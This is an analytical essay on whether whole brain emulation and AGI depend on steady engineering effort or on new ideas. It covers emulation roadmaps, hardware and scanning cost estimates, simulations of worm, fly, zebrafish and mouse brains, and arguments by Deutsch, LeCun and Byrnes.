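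Translation was far harder. People tracing cell membranes by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A human brain has about 1.4 × 10^15 cubic micrometres, so tracing all of it would take one person at least 160 billion years. Software now does most of this work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods have cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more, and that correcting the remaining errors costs about as much as taking the images.

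Even a perfect tracing does not show how strongly each connection acts. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating such properties the hardest and least understood part of the process. For example, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, but they look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. Researchers can try to infer the missing values by adjusting a model until it behaves like a recorded neuron. But quite different sets of values can produce the same recorded activity, and most values in between do not reproduce it.

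By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, simulating the body and its surroundings would take less than a thousandth of the computing power of their lowest serious estimate for the brain. They estimated about 10^14 FLOP/s for a body with 600 simulated muscles, and several times that for a convincing world to see, hear and touch. A crude environment, like that of a video game, would be enough for early tests.

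### Levels of detail and their hardware dates

The computing power the brain model needs depends on how detailed it is. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from a functional outline to quantum physics. The table gives seven of them, with the year in which $1 million was expected to buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary-computer trend |
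|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, with average activity | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking network: every neuron and connection | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology: voltages and currents in about 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, with about 100 chemicals | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| The same, with about 1,000 proteins and other chemicals | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
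| The same, with the proteins' states and locations | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom got the dates by extending past trends in computing power per dollar, which had grown tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. They described the requirements as debatable, order-of-magnitude estimates.

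Some of the arithmetic needs correcting. For the spiking network, they list 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which gives 10^19, not 10^18. For electrophysiology, they multiplied 1,000 FLOP per millisecond by 10,000 time steps per second, but a second has only 1,000 milliseconds, so the correct result is 10^21. An appendix errs in the opposite direction with a similar model, treating a per-millisecond figure as per-second and arriving at 1.2 × 10^18, which is a thousand times too low. A tenfold error shifts a projected date by about four to six years.

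The supercomputer dates also seem to assume a budget of $100 million. The 2008 entry refers to Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that cost about that much. By the roadmap's price formula, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2026, so every date in that column should be roughly seven years later.

The optimistic growth rate itself proved fairly accurate. At the prices Carlsmith gave for 2020, $1 million bought 100 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which together could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s. For that year, the roadmap's supercomputer formula gives 1.8 × 10^16, and its formula for ordinary computers gives 2.6 × 10^14. The comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it was, because it includes only the cost of the chips and counts the low-precision arithmetic used in AI.

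The largest data centres now have enough raw speed for the middle levels. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so Colossus 2, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, reaches about 1.5 × 10^21. That is far above what a spiking network requires and slightly above the corrected figure for electrophysiology, but thousands of times below what a model that includes the brain's chemistry would need.

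Memory has become a tighter limit than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia chip, is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven chips. A human spiking network of 8,000 terabytes would need about 28,000. The chips would also have to exchange signals constantly, because neurons connect to others all over the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammals. Running the emulation at a hundredth of real time would reduce the FLOP/s needed to a hundredth, but it would still need the same amount of memory.

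### Why an emulation needs more than the brain's useful computation

Carlsmith's main range for the brain was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and all but the coarsest of the levels above exceed it. One reason is that the spiking-network figure, unlike Carlsmith's, includes an update for every connection at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also gives a less demanding formula, which updates neurons at every step but connections only when a signal arrives. With 10^11 neurons, steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 connections per neuron and one signal a second through each connection, there are 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 signals per second. At about ten FLOP each, they require 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

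The other reason is that Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software. People who copy a brain because they don't understand it can't tell which parts they could leave out, so they have to include anything that might matter. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones.

Izhikevich's neuron model needs about a hundredth of the computation of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and he found it by analysing the mathematics of those equations. Sandberg and Bostrom thought similar shortcuts might work for smaller parts of the neuron, but only for someone who understood how those parts behave. An emulation project can therefore make up for missing insight with more computing power, about a hundred times as much in this case.

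### Imaging a mouse and a human brain

Scanning time is easier to estimate in detail, because microscopes have known speeds. At 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, so a cubic millimetre contains 8 × 10^14 of them.

In 2008 a good electron microscope recorded about a million voxels per second with one beam. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that within ten years machines with 1,000 beams would each record a billion voxels per second. They assumed that only a tenth of the tissue would need the finest resolution, since the insides of cell bodies and the long fibers of white matter could be scanned more coarsely.

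| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 500 mm³ | 1.4 million mm³ |
| Voxels | 4 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Raw data at one byte per voxel | 0.4 exabytes | 1,100 exabytes |
| One 1,000-beam microscope, all tissue | 13 years | 35,000 years |
| One 1,000-beam microscope, a tenth of the tissue | 15 months | 3,500 years |
| 1,000 such microscopes, a tenth of the tissue | 11 hours | 3.5 years |

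Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that brain images would take up about 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human at a similar resolution, or about two bytes per voxel. New compression methods can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a project need not keep all the images, since software could extract the cells and connections from each batch and then discard the images.

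Slicing a human brain would also be a large job. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that it would take 1,000 machines three and a half years, even if each worked ten times as fast as the 2008 prototype.

This is the part of the plan most like ordinary grind. Buying a thousand microscopes requires no new ideas, and twice as many would halve the time. The difficulty is the cost. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the full cost of mapping a neuron, adjusted for inflation, has fallen from about $16,500 for the original map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and the 10^11 of a human about $10 trillion. Both totals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricately branched.

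Sandberg and Bostrom used $1 billion as the budget of a "Manhattan project" for emulation. For a human brain, that allows one cent per neuron, so the cost per neuron would have to fall another 10,000-fold. It fell 165-fold in the 39 years to 2025, and at that rate the project would become affordable in about 2095. Better tracing software could make that date much earlier, and a sponsor with more money could start before the cost reached one cent. Still, this estimate is much later than the one from hardware trends.

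### Forecasts of when emulation arrives

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before the middle of the century if electrophysiological detail is enough, and that emulations of small mammals could come one or two decades earlier. They based the forecast on when the necessary hardware would be available, and expected the main obstacles to be funding for scanning facilities and computing power. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on the computer instead of $1 million would bring the dates forward by 11 to 19 years.

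The other capabilities have no comparable trend. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the necessary technologies by what drives their development. A mass market drives improvements in computers, and the games industry and medicine fund work on simulated bodies and worlds. Microscopy and brain modelling depend on research grants. Some other technologies, such as those for handling huge numbers of tissue slices and inferring a cell's function from its image, would have few uses outside emulation and brain mapping. Sandberg and Bostrom considered these the hardest to forecast because so few people work on them. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation.

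A hardware date is therefore the earliest possible date for emulation, which has to wait for whichever capability comes last. If computing, scanning and translation each have an even chance of being ready by 2050 and progress independently, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. It could be as high as one in two if they advance together because money for one brings money for the others. Sandberg later built a simulation on this principle that repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities, including the level of detail required, and records when the last capability arrives.

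Robin Hanson, the economist whose growth model Armstrong tested, took part in the 2007 workshop. Since the 1990s he has argued that emulation may arrive before AI that people design from scratch. He compares it to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers can rewrite the program, which requires understanding it, or they can write an emulator for the old machine and run the program unchanged. If evolution has left the mind's software too tangled to understand, emulation could be quicker. Hanson argues that progress on designed AI is limited by insight, whereas emulation will be possible once scanning, cell models and computers are all good enough.

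The argument has weakened because training can also produce working software that nobody understands, so emulation has lost much of its advantage. AI development also attracts far more money than emulation does. Mapping a brain already depends on AI to trace the cells, so advanced AI is more likely to help produce the first human emulation than to arrive after it.

### Someone has to know which level is enough

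All these dates depend on choosing a row in the table of levels. That choice relies on an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, which is that the large-scale behaviour of a system doesn't depend on the details of its smallest parts. Computers have this property, so an engineer can predict what one will do from its bits, without following the electric currents in each transistor. Turbulent fluids lack it, so a forecaster who leaves out the small eddies will get the large ones wrong. If the brain has no scale separation at a level that is practical to simulate, emulation is infeasible.

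An informal poll at the workshop put the required level of detail between a spiking network and a model with about 100 chemicals. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes. Even the consensus range covers seven orders of magnitude in computing power. The roadmap's dates for that range are 2019 to 2044 by one trend and 2042 to 2087 by the other. This unanswered question in neuroscience alone makes the forecast uncertain by 25 to 45 years, not counting any uncertainty about chips or microscopes.

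To find out how much detail an emulation needs, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested modelling a small piece of nervous tissue at the finest level possible, then simplifying the model step by step and noting when its behaviour changed. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question central and unresolved. They list features whose importance is poorly understood, including direct electrical links between neurons, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. They plan to collect complete data on small animals and test which features an emulation can do without.

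Emulating a brain in finer detail takes more than extra computing power. A believer in grind could reply that nobody needs to know the right level of detail in advance, because if a spiking network fails, engineers can add currents, then chemicals, then proteins, until the copy works. But electron microscopes show very little of a cell's chemistry, so a project that found it needed protein concentrations would have to scan another brain with methods that do not yet exist at that scale. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that extra money can easily expand scanning and computing, but that gaps in neuroscience are "less responsive to investment".

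A failed emulation would also be hard to diagnose, because the model might lack a necessary kind of detail or might have the right kind with the wrong values. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of a brain's natural activity often cannot determine those values, and that researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and watch how the rest respond. They can do this in a worm or a young fish, but not for most of the cells in a human brain.

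Emulation therefore still depends on discovering how much detail is enough. That is a better defined problem than finding an unknown idea about intelligence, because researchers can say what they are looking for, design experiments to find it and get partial answers from animals with a few hundred or a few thousand neurons. Successfully emulating a small animal would show that the level of detail used is enough for that animal, but a human brain might need more.

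## What brain maps and simulations show so far

Small animals are a fair test of whether emulation is only a matter of work and resources, because microscopes and computers can already handle their nervous systems. Neuroscientists have completely mapped the wiring of a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's brain, and have built models from both maps. Zanichelli and colleagues rated models of several species on ten aspects of realism, and no model scored highly on all ten.

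### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which link cells electrically.

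Computing power stopped being the obstacle to emulating the worm long ago. By Carlsmith's figures for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, simulating 300 neurons takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and the fastest supercomputer of 1997 was about 4,000 times faster. Someone forecasting from hardware would have expected an emulated worm before 2000.

The worm's wiring map, like any other, leaves out the strengths of the connections and the ion channels that determine each neuron's electrical properties. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, so models of spiking neurons don't fit them well.

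The map also omits neuropeptide signalling. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have found 461 peptide-receptor pairings. Carlsmith thought such signals would take little computation to model, but that doesn't help a modeller who has no measurements of them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in up to half of their synaptic connections. White and colleagues combined sections from five animals, so probably no worm ever had exactly the nervous system on their map.

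In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between neurons in the worm. They used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and watched the others through calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all directed pairs in a worm. Signals often did not flow as expected from the wiring, because of chemical signalling outside the synapses.

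Modellers have had to fill the gaps in other ways. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, borrowed many ion-channel values from other species. Its simulated neurons moved a simulated body, but the body sent no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, includes that feedback. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does. Its developers checked five neurons against direct electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, so the model's success is only partly due to the wiring.

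Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, and could predict brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. For the best-scaling design, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting 180 time steps instead of 20 would take about 30 times as much data, or 8,400 worms. The figure follows if error has to fall ninefold, which takes nearly five doublings. This is a small-scale grind argument, with the usual risk of extrapolation. Even if it is right, the resulting model would predict brain activity well but would receive no sensory input and control no body.

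Someone who believes in grind can fairly reply that the worm has never had a large, coordinated project. Researchers could not activate its neurons with light until 2005, and they still struggle to track neurons in an animal that keeps bending. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of its neurons at once. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. A funder could pay for that work. The worm is therefore strong evidence that a scan and a fast computer are not enough, but weaker evidence that money and effort are not enough.

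### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its errors.

Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, built a model from this map with several colleagues. It has about 127,400 neurons, each a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron. Incoming signals raise or lower the unit's voltage, which drifts back towards its resting level between signals. When the voltage passes a threshold, the unit fires and resets. A connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that is the same across the whole brain. Whether the connection excites or inhibits depends on which transmitter the sending neuron probably uses.

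That constant was the only value Shiu and colleagues had to fit. They chose it so that a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the effects with experiments on real flies, mainly in the circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

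The results from Shiu and colleagues' model are probably the best evidence that a wiring map can predict function with little other information. The model had only one adjustable number, so they could not have fitted it to 164 separate results. But they set that number using the feeding circuit, which was also one of the two main test cases. Predicting whether a neuron contributes to a response is also much easier than reproducing a brain's activity from moment to moment.

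In Shiu's model, no neuron fires until a stimulus reaches it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no visible effect. Many real neurons are active at rest, and inhibition can quieten them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural resting level. Shiu's model also has no gap junctions and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals.

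Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used training to supply the missing values. They modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, in 721 repeating columns, and trained the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips. Training could change how strongly each type of connection acted and how quickly each type of neuron responded, but could not add or remove connections. The trained network reproduced known features of the fly's vision, including cells that respond to one direction of motion. These results depended heavily on the right wiring and on knowing which connections were inhibitory.

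To use this method, the modeller has to know what the circuit is for. Decades of experiments had shown that the fly's visual system detects motion, so motion detection was a safe choice of training goal. Nobody could write down a similar goal for most parts of a human brain. Yet the attraction of emulation was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it.

### The simulated fly of 2026

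In early March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company said that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and that no one had produced multiple behaviours this way before. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, says Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

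Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes the fly as a work in progress and a first step, and credits the FlyWire connectome and earlier models, including Lappalainen's.

The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* raised two questions that a video of a moving fly can't answer. The first was how the brain model controlled the body at all, since it seemed to have no equivalent of the ventral nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons in a male. The second was whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as a patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons like a compass needle as the fly turns.

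Lifelike movement is weak evidence about the brain behind it, because the parts that connect brain to body may be producing most of the movement. *The digital sphinx* tests this by connecting a model based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, a deliberately absurd combination. The layers between them have adjustable parameters, which reinforcement learning trains to produce walking. If a worm's wiring can drive a walking fly, walking cannot show that a model has captured a fly's brain. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues had already trained an ordinary artificial neural network, with no connectome, to make a detailed simulated fly walk and fly. One peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx* took its main purpose to be a rebuttal of Eon's claims.

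### Wiring and activity from the same animal

To find out how a brain's structure determines its function, researchers need to record an animal's brain activity and then map the wiring of the same brain. Young zebrafish are well suited to this because they are transparent and have only about 100,000 neurons.

For a public test called ZAPBench, researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes. Modellers try to predict 30 seconds of activity from the previous 10 seconds. The recording has one image per second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. In one attempt, adding data from two other fish to the training did not improve the predictions. Researchers are also mapping the recorded fish's connectome, the wiring between its neurons, to test how much it improves predictions.

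In a smaller study, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in part of a zebrafish's brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. Their very simple model, with connection strengths based on synapse counts, correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each group of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish. Like Shiu's result, this suggests that wiring can predict much of a circuit's behavior when the circuit's job is well understood.

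The largest dataset combining neural activity and wiring comes from a mouse. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex for nearly 20 hours over six days. The team then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with electron microscopes. Software detected 523 million synapses in this volume, which contains about 120,000 neurons but is only 0.2% of the brain. By early 2025 people had corrected the tracing of just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

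Some values missing from brain maps, such as the strength of synapses, may be possible to estimate from the images. In 2021, Holler and colleagues used electrical recordings and electron microscopy to show that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. If the relationship holds elsewhere, researchers could use a scan to estimate the strengths of billions of synapses that nobody will ever measure directly.

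Other work shows that a model can pass one test and fail another. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones around them. They adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model did not reproduce the measured pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. They improved the fit by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas.

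Models can also predict brain activity very well without copying the brain's wiring. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it predicted how real neurons would respond to new films. They could adapt it to another mouse by keeping the core fixed and retraining only the parts that handle input and output. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, this is a simulation, because the network need not compute its outputs the way the mouse's brain does.

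### Simulations as large as a human brain

Supercomputers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. The table compares two of them.

| | Cerebellum model, 2021 | Digital Twin Brain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 68 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 5.4 trillion | 47.8 trillion |
| Hardware | 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer | 14,012 graphics chips |
| Speed compared with a real brain | 578 times slower | 65 to 119 times slower |
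| Source of the wiring | Statistical rules from anatomy | Brain scans that average over 3-millimetre cubes |

A human brain has an estimated 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, so even the larger model had less than half the lowest estimate. But more synapses would not have made it an emulation, because nobody knows which neurons connect to which in a human brain. The developers of the Digital Twin Brain used scans to estimate how many connections run between regions, but had to assign the individual connections at random. If a person's memories depend on particular synapses, such a model does not contain those memories.

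Fitting the model to brain data does not solve the problem. The Digital Twin Brain's developers tuned it to the brain scans of people who were rating images. The simulated signal correlated with the real one at 0.75 across the cortex, and the model's predicted ratings correlated with the actual ones at about 0.66. But each point in such a scan averages over a very large number of neurons, and a vast number of different networks could produce the same average.

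The same criticism applies to the Blue Brain Project, which spent years on a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex. The latest version of the model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Since no suitable connectome existed, the project's software placed simulated neurons in a virtual volume, connected them where their branches came close, and then removed connections until the density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a brain built this way is realistic only statistically.

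A simulation can become more detailed without reproducing the wiring of a real brain. The Allen Institute (2025) and Japanese collaborators used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse at rest, following ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each neuron. The simulation was an impressive test of hardware and software, but no one has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the model's connections cannot copy those of any particular mouse.

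### What it costs to map a neuron

The grind view has done best in brain mapping. Zheng and colleagues published the first complete images of an adult fly's brain in 2018 and needed an average of 11.2 hours to trace each neuron. FlyWire cut this to 19 minutes by having software trace the cells and people correct its mistakes.

Mammalian neurons take far longer to correct. In MICrONS, correcting the nearby part of one cortical neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human corrections another $7–21 billion. That is about $4 per neuron for the images and $100 to $300 for the corrections. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a less precise figure of more than $1 billion for the corrections.

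Mapping a whole human brain is infeasible at present rates. Reviewers working on a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate, or the full-time work of 150 million people for a year.

Better software could quickly reduce the time needed for correction. A 2025 preprint describes PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons and then judges which results have plausible shapes. It reportedly sped up correction 84-fold on high-quality images. The same gain on human tissue would cut 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion, or nearly two million working years. That is still far too much, but another hundredfold gain would put the work within reach of a very large project.

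Light microscopes may also replace some electron microscopes. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue evenly so that an ordinary microscope can resolve details that were too small before. LICONN, a method from 2025, expands tissue about 16-fold. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so one microscope would need about 370 years for the whole brain, compared with about 80 for one of the fastest electron microscopes. But LICONN uses a standard and fairly cheap microscope, and it can label proteins that show whether a synapse excites or inhibits and where the gap junctions are. These labels provide some of the information that the worm's map lacked.

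Another method, PRISM, makes tracing errors less serious. A virus gives each neuron genes for a random combination drawn from 18 marker proteins. If the software loses a fibre where a slice is damaged, it can look for the same combination on the other side of the damage. In a sample of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with a single colour. For the method to work on a whole brain, the virus has to reach nearly every neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that will require further breakthroughs in delivery.

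The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold since the worm's map, halving about every five years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 report, projects that it will fall towards $1 by 2030. It would have to halve every nine months to reach $1 from $100 in 2025. At $1 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $70 million and mapping a human brain about $90 billion. The tracing results make a faster decline plausible, but the projection relies on very few data points, which come from different species.

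### Where more effort has not been enough

Methods for recording brain activity have also improved steadily. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubled about every five years for decades and has grown faster since optical methods arrived. The record is about a million, in a mouse. That is only about 1% of its brain, and the microscope took just two images per second.

This trend will probably hit a physical limit before it reaches the whole mouse brain. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Researchers can slice a dead brain and image it for years to map its structure, but they have to record activity in a living, intact one. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect modellers to infer most neurons' behaviour from structure. They propose learning the rules that link the two in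 worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to larger brains.

Learning is another problem because a connectome shows a brain at only one moment. Synapses can change within minutes, and neurons' branches grow or retract over days and weeks. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers still largely can't track these structural changes reliably. Shiu's model keeps every connection fixed, so it can't form memories as a real fly does, such as a male's memory of being rejected by a female. Modellers have several rules for how synapses change, but the simpler ones fail to reproduce how real synapses respond to different firing rates or to bursts of spikes. Without the right rules, an emulated person might wake with old memories but be unable to form new ones.

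Researchers also have no agreed way to recognise success. They could compare a model's activity with a recording, but small errors grow over time, and even the same animal does not respond identically twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any difference smaller than this natural variation. Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a simulated animal must behave like a real one in new situations. *The digital sphinx* shows that behaviour can be very misleading as evidence when a trained layer sits between brain and body. A harder test is to silence or stimulate neurons in both the animal and the model and check whether they respond alike, as Shiu and colleagues did.

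The 2025 report attributes all this mainly to a shortage of measurements. Its summary says the main barrier is the need for "more and higher quality experimental data", not hardware or algorithms. If so, much of the remaining work is still grind, but it consists of biological experiments, which have no equivalent of Moore's law.

But the plan also assumes that rules from small animals will hold in large ones. The worm's graded signals make it a poor guide to mammals. Even among mammals, macaque neurons receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons. Holler's link between a synapse's size and its strength is the kind of rule the plan needs, but it covers one property of one type of tissue. Nobody knows how many such rules an emulation requires, or whether researchers could detect a wrong one in a brain too large to record.

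## The case that new ideas are still needed

Brain emulation was supposed to work without new ideas, but it turned out to need some. Several prominent researchers think AI that learns from data needs them too.

In hindsight, almost any advance can look like either a stroke of insight or routine work. The label is less arbitrary if we ask whether someone could have scheduled the advance beforehand, as chipmakers schedule a new generation of chips, and whether several groups reached it independently. If several groups did, shared conditions such as cheaper computers probably determined the timing more than one person's inspiration did.

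### Deutsch on the missing theory of knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch made a radical version of the argument in *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. He is certain that AGI is possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks the missing piece is a philosophical theory of how minds create new explanations.

Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that people form theories by guessing and then use criticism and experiment to throw out bad guesses, rather than deriving theories from observations. For example, he had seen thousands of calendar dates, all in years that began with 19, yet he fully expected the change to 20. A program that only extended the pattern would have predicted 19 again.

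If Deutsch is right, developers cannot produce AGI by rewarding a program for the outputs they want, because nobody can specify an explanation that does not exist yet. He said a single idea might be enough, because human DNA differs so little from a chimpanzee's, but it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has had. Nobody could schedule that idea, because knowing when it will arrive would require knowing roughly what it is.

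In a discussion of *Creative blocks*, one reader replied that creativity has to be some form of search, and that experience with similar problems makes the search more efficient. This seems to me the right objection to raise, because developers can build a system that generates guesses and tests them, and Sutton credits AlphaProof with discovery for doing so.

 

The calendar example has also lost some force, since language models handle it easily. Deutsch could answer that the explanation they use comes from people who wrote it down. Whether a model has ever produced a new explanation would still be an open question.

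Deutsch also wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress in six decades. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* objected that probabilistic graphical models, a way of reasoning under uncertainty, were an important advance. But Deutsch does not count such advances. *Knowledge creation and its risks*, a summary of one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists his view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If that view is applied strictly, it is hard for any benchmark result to count against him.

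In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether he would be convinced by a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said he would. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet that standard, because the problem was already 167 years old and no outsider knows which ideas came from Claude.

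### LeCun on the limits of language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts that machines can become intelligent by learning but thinks developers are training the wrong kind of model. In his view, a system that predicts text lacks an adequate internal model of the physical world to plan with. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds such "world models" from video and other sensory data. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

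One of his older arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a small chance e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand and n at 10,000, that is about one in 22,000. Reasoning models routinely write that much and still reach correct answers, so the assumption must be wrong. They can notice a mistake and go back, so an early error need not ruin the answer.

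LeCun's argument from learning speed has held up better. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, and no AI system learns a comparable skill from so little. A defender of scaling can reply that the teenager arrives with years of visual experience and an evolved visual system, and that developers can supply more video if text is too narrow. Supplying more video is grind, but finding a method that learns from it what a child learns may not be. LeCun doesn't say when such a method will be found.

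Sceptics' specific claims have usually held up less well than their broader ones. Brooks (2017), a roboticist, wrote that abundant computing power did not mean programs were close to doing AI research. As evidence, he said that no program understood a one-page piece of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. In METR's speedrun tests, AI agents have since found real speedups in a record-setting training program. His broader point still holds, because computing power alone was not enough to predict this result.

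### Byrnes on a brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects the missing idea to be a learning algorithm that the human brain already uses but nobody has yet worked out. In *Foom and Doom 1* he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core. People invented language, science and technology with nobody to imitate, whereas language models start by imitating vast amounts of human writing. He thinks the brain's algorithm could run on modest hardware, and that the first version good enough to matter would be only slightly easier to build than a superintelligent one.

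This view is almost the reverse of a grind argument. Compute forecasts would give little warning, and a small team might succeed first. Byrnes's precedents for simple ideas that appeared late or abruptly include wheeled suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

A detailed reply to the post points out that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of a modern language model, yet getting from the core idea to today's systems took years of research. The reply adds that developers could probably combine a new method with imitation or existing language models, which would make its arrival more gradual. Another commenter, on a later copy of *Foom and Doom 1*, observes that language models are the main reason anyone expects AGI soon. These models might invent the better method themselves, but presumably only after they match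 human researchers.

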